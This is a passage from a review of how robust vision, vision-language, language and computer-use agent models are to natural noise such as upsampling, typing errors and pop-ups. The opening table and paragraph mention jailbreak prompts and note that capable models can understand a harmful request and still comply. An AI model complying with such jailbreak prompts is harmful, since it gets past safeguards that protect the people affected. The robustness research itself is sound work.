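| Jailbreak prompts written by another language model | −42.8% |
| Jailbreak prompts found with gradients | −28.4% |

Models rank in almost exactly the same order on difficult natural photographs as on clean ones, but resistance to attack doesn't rise with capability. The AdvGLUE result may have little to do with the attacks, because the unaltered tasks had a correlation of 61.7%.

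Ren and colleagues suggest that robustness to fixed sets of adversarial inputs is more likely to correlate with capability than robustness to attacks that respond to the model. This fits the earlier argument that an attacker who moves first is much like natural noise. A question written to fool a 2019 model is just a hard question for a later one. The jailbreak results don't quite fit, though, because those prompts were also fixed in advance, yet robustness to them correlated negatively with capability. A model can understand a harmful request and still comply, so refusing probably depends more on how the developer trained it than on its general ability.

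The −41.8% correlation comes from 63 classifiers that had all gone through adversarial training. A mixture of training radii could produce a negative correlation by itself, because a larger radius usually lowers clean accuracy. The result therefore doesn't show that making a given network larger makes it easier to attack, but it does mean that better accuracy can't be expected to bring robustness to attack with it.

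Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will persist as models grow. By that standard, ImageNet-A is a poor target. They didn't test software-generated corruptions such as those in ImageNet-C, but they complain that research on corruptions began with scores that controlled for capability and then moved away from them. One such score is relative mCE, which subtracts a network's error on clean pictures.

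### Enlarged, warped and upside-down pictures

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, still fail when the pictures are altered in some ordinary ways. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. It used 49 kinds of alteration, most at three severities, for 133 settings in total. The models answered 869 questions from MMBench, most of which require looking at the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which test specialist knowledge and reasoning.

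On MMBench, between 64% and 91% of the mild alterations lowered a model's accuracy by no more than one point. But each of the nine models in the main comparison lost 26 to 34 points under at least one setting, usually strong upsampling, which enlarges a picture by filling in new pixels between the old ones. Elastic warping was nearly as harmful, while severe darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average.

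To put the losses in proportion, Saxena and colleagues measured how much each model needed the picture at all:

relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − accuracy on altered pictures) ÷ (clean accuracy − accuracy with no picture)

On MMBench, strong upsampling removed 66% of the gain the models got from seeing the picture, and strong warping removed 54%. The models lost fewer points on MMMU-Pro because the picture had added only about 12 points there, compared with 47 on MMBench. In two cases, though, the smallest Qwen model did worse with an altered picture than with none.

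These findings matter because real systems routinely resize camera images before passing them to a model. Tang and colleagues' work on decoding and resizing had already shown that classifiers are sensitive to resizing, though the effect was far smaller.

Some of the other results are less convincing as evidence of weakness. Turning the picture upside down lowered the MMBench score by 10.3 points, inverting its colours by 10.1 and mirroring it by 6.9. But the test kept the original questions and answers. If a question asks what is to the left of the tree, or what colour the car is, the alteration changes the right answer, and the model is marked wrong for describing the altered picture correctly. The usual assumption that a disturbed picture keeps its label doesn't hold for such questions.

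The strangest result came from frosted-glass blur, which did less harm as its severity rose. At its mildest, it lowered the MMBench score by 8.1 points, more than most alterations did at their most severe. Saxena and colleagues take this as a sign that how severe an alteration looks to a person is a poor guide to how difficult it is for a model. That may be right, but such a regular reversal could also come from the way the benchmark generates the blur, which would be worth checking with another implementation.

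The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the models are vulnerable to warping and resampling because they divide pictures into patches, whose contents these changes disturb more than noise or dim light does. Severe shot noise still lowered Gemma's score by 12.9 points and the Qwen models' scores by 5.1.

Model size made little difference. The Qwen model with 30 billion parameters lost up to 29.4 points, and the one with 4 billion lost up to 26.3. The benchmark did not include the leading commercial models, which are much larger than any of these.

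### Compressed models on small devices

Phones, cars and robots often run models that developers have shrunk to save memory. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, with SmolVLM2, which has only 500 million parameters. Moderate blur lowered each model's score by three points, although shrunken models might be expected to be more fragile.

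The test used 100 pictures, all of which both models had classified correctly when clean, so a difference of three points is only three pictures. Compressing the Qwen model to 4 bits made it three points more sensitive to blur, which is also too small a difference to rely on. The experiment does not show whether small models are more sensitive to natural noise.

The models differed much more on clean images. When Erol asked whether a plainly visible object was absent, SmolVLM2 wrongly answered yes in every trial on one dataset, while the Qwen model did so in 14% of trials. For a small device, misinterpreting the question may be a bigger risk than blurry images.

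### Typing errors

Text also has natural noise, such as typing mistakes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated the mistakes people make on real keyboards in 12 languages in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. Their program replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds a letter, drops a letter, or swaps two letters typed by different hands. It puts more errors in longer words and leaves numbers intact so that maths problems keep their answers. In most languages, people found these errors more natural than random ones.

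The tests covered 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The damage depended heavily on the task. One error per ten words hardly affected the models' ability to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Mathematical reasoning suffered most. The Qwen models' accuracy on school-level problems fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at seven errors per ten words, and the same pattern appeared on harder competition problems. This is probably because a single misread word early in a solution can spoil every later step.

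Larger models were somewhat more robust. With one error per ten words, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score and the largest lost 3.7%. For OLMo the loss fell from 9.5% to 4.3%, but for Qwen it was 5.7% for both the smallest and largest models. Training models to follow instructions raised their scores but didn't make them less sensitive to errors, and neither did showing them more worked examples.

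People usually type Japanese by entering the sound of a word in Roman letters, which software converts into Japanese characters. If someone types "sanak" instead of "sanka" (participation), the software produces a meaningless string. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, tested 11 models on 384 multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy fell from 60.9% to 56.2% when two keystrokes were swapped and to 54.2% when one keystroke was wrong.

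Three other kinds of mistake made almost no difference. One replaces a word with another that sounds the same. This would briefly baffle a person, but the rest of the sentence usually makes the meaning clear, and apparently it did for the models too.

Larger models were not clearly more robust. With one wrong keystroke, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, lost about a fifth of its accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. Of the three largest models, each with 20 billion parameters, two also lost about a fifth and the third lost about an eighth.

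### Pop-ups and other interruptions

Computer-use agents, which operate a computer by viewing the screen, clicking and typing, face disturbances that no picture benchmark covers. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds nine of them to each of the 369 desktop tasks in OSWorld, an existing benchmark, for a total of 3,321 disturbed tasks. Five affect what the agent sees: pop-ups, a change of screen resolution, stray marks, subtitles and overlapping windows. Two are unexpected actions, an accidental click and a window that minimises itself. The last two are a lost network connection and a login prompt.

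The success rates below include an average over the nine disturbances, without the undisturbed run that the paper counts in its own average. UI-TARS is a family of models trained specifically for operating computers:

| Agent | Undisturbed | Pop-ups | Resolution change | Login demand | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.2% | 10.3% | 11.7% | 10.5% | 18.1% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 22.4% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 9.4% | 16.4% |
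| UI-TARS-7B | 16.2% | 13.1% | 10.0% | 8.3% | 12.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.0% | 1.9% | 6.4% | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 5.2% | 7.0% | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 1.4% | 4.8% | 3.3% | 3.5% |

A pop-up more than halved the best agent's success rate, even though a person would simply close it. Sun and colleagues saw this agent click on pop-ups that weren't in its way and miss its targets after the resolution changed. When an accidental click opened a menu, it carried on with the menu instead of returning to the task. It kept repeating the same action when the network was down.

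Some failures don't show a lack of robustness. An agent that doesn't know the password can't log in, however well it sees the screen. The agents also had only a few steps for each task, and closing a pop-up used some of them. The general-purpose models completed so few of the undisturbed tasks (5.4% for GPT-4o, or about 20 of 369) that we can learn little from the drop in their success rates.

As with the language models, robustness didn't increase with parameter count. UI-TARS-72B kept 73% of its success rate without disturbances on average, and the two models a tenth of its size kept 75% and 79%.

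Sun and colleagues then trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B further in disturbed environments and added a second model, the onlooker, which describes every change on the screen and checks at the start whether anything is wrong. If it finds a fault, it sends a restart request. Success rose from 10.3% to 21.5% with pop-ups and from 10.5% to 20.2% with login demands, but by less than a percentage point after a resolution change. Success without disturbances also rose, to 27.8%. The training tasks came from the benchmark, so some of the improvement may be due to familiarity with the tasks.

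All the general-purpose models in this test have much more capable successors. Current agents complete more of the undisturbed tasks, but we can't tell from these results whether a pop-up makes them fail a smaller share of the tasks they would otherwise complete.

### Better models or a more familiar test

This evidence may mean that scale is solving natural noise. EVA-02-L recognised 58.2% of the pictures with vertical lines, while the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 recognised 18.8%. Nobody is known to have trained the EVA models on vertical lines, so familiarity with the distortion can't easily explain the 39-point gap. Something in the newer models, whether their size, design or variety of training data, carries over to pictures unlike any they have seen.

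The other reading is that web data has only changed which distortions are unfamiliar to a model. Li and colleagues trained one of their web-scale models further on 336,000 pictures with LAION-C's own distortions, to check that the pictures still contained enough information to be classified. Accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, from 69.8% to 96.8% on glitches and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. The gain on vertical lines, about 42 points, was slightly larger than the difference between the ResNet-50 and EVA-02-L.

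Tests with typing errors give mixed evidence that models handle noise better when they have seen it in training. On maths problems with seven errors per ten words, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters scored 38.8% with keyboard-based errors and 12.0% with random ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen the more realistic keyboard-based kind in its training text. But when they tested real human errors from Wikipedia's edit history, it scored only 16.4%. Some of those edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, which may explain part of the drop, but the result still weakens their explanation.

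Differences between languages fit the web-data explanation better. With one error per ten words, the Qwen models lost 17.5% of their score in Bengali and 5.6% in English, which is far more common on the web. Russian is an exception, since the Gemma models lost 11.9% even though there is plenty of Russian text online.

Both readings are probably partly right. Larger and better-trained models handle strange inputs better than older ones did, but they handle familiar disturbances better still, and a high score on ImageNet-C can't separate the two effects. A cleaner experiment would train the same model twice, once on a full set of web pictures and once on that set with all the blurred, noisy and heavily compressed ones removed, and compare the results on ImageNet-C.

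Whether a model trained on web-scale data can handle unfamiliar noise hardly matters for a phone camera, because its noise is much like the noise in billions of pictures online. It matters more for an endoscope or an infrared camera, whose typical faults are scarce on the web. Endoscopes don't produce the vertical lines in LAION-C, but those lines may still be a better guide to how a model will handle such faults than the fog and blur in ImageNet-C.
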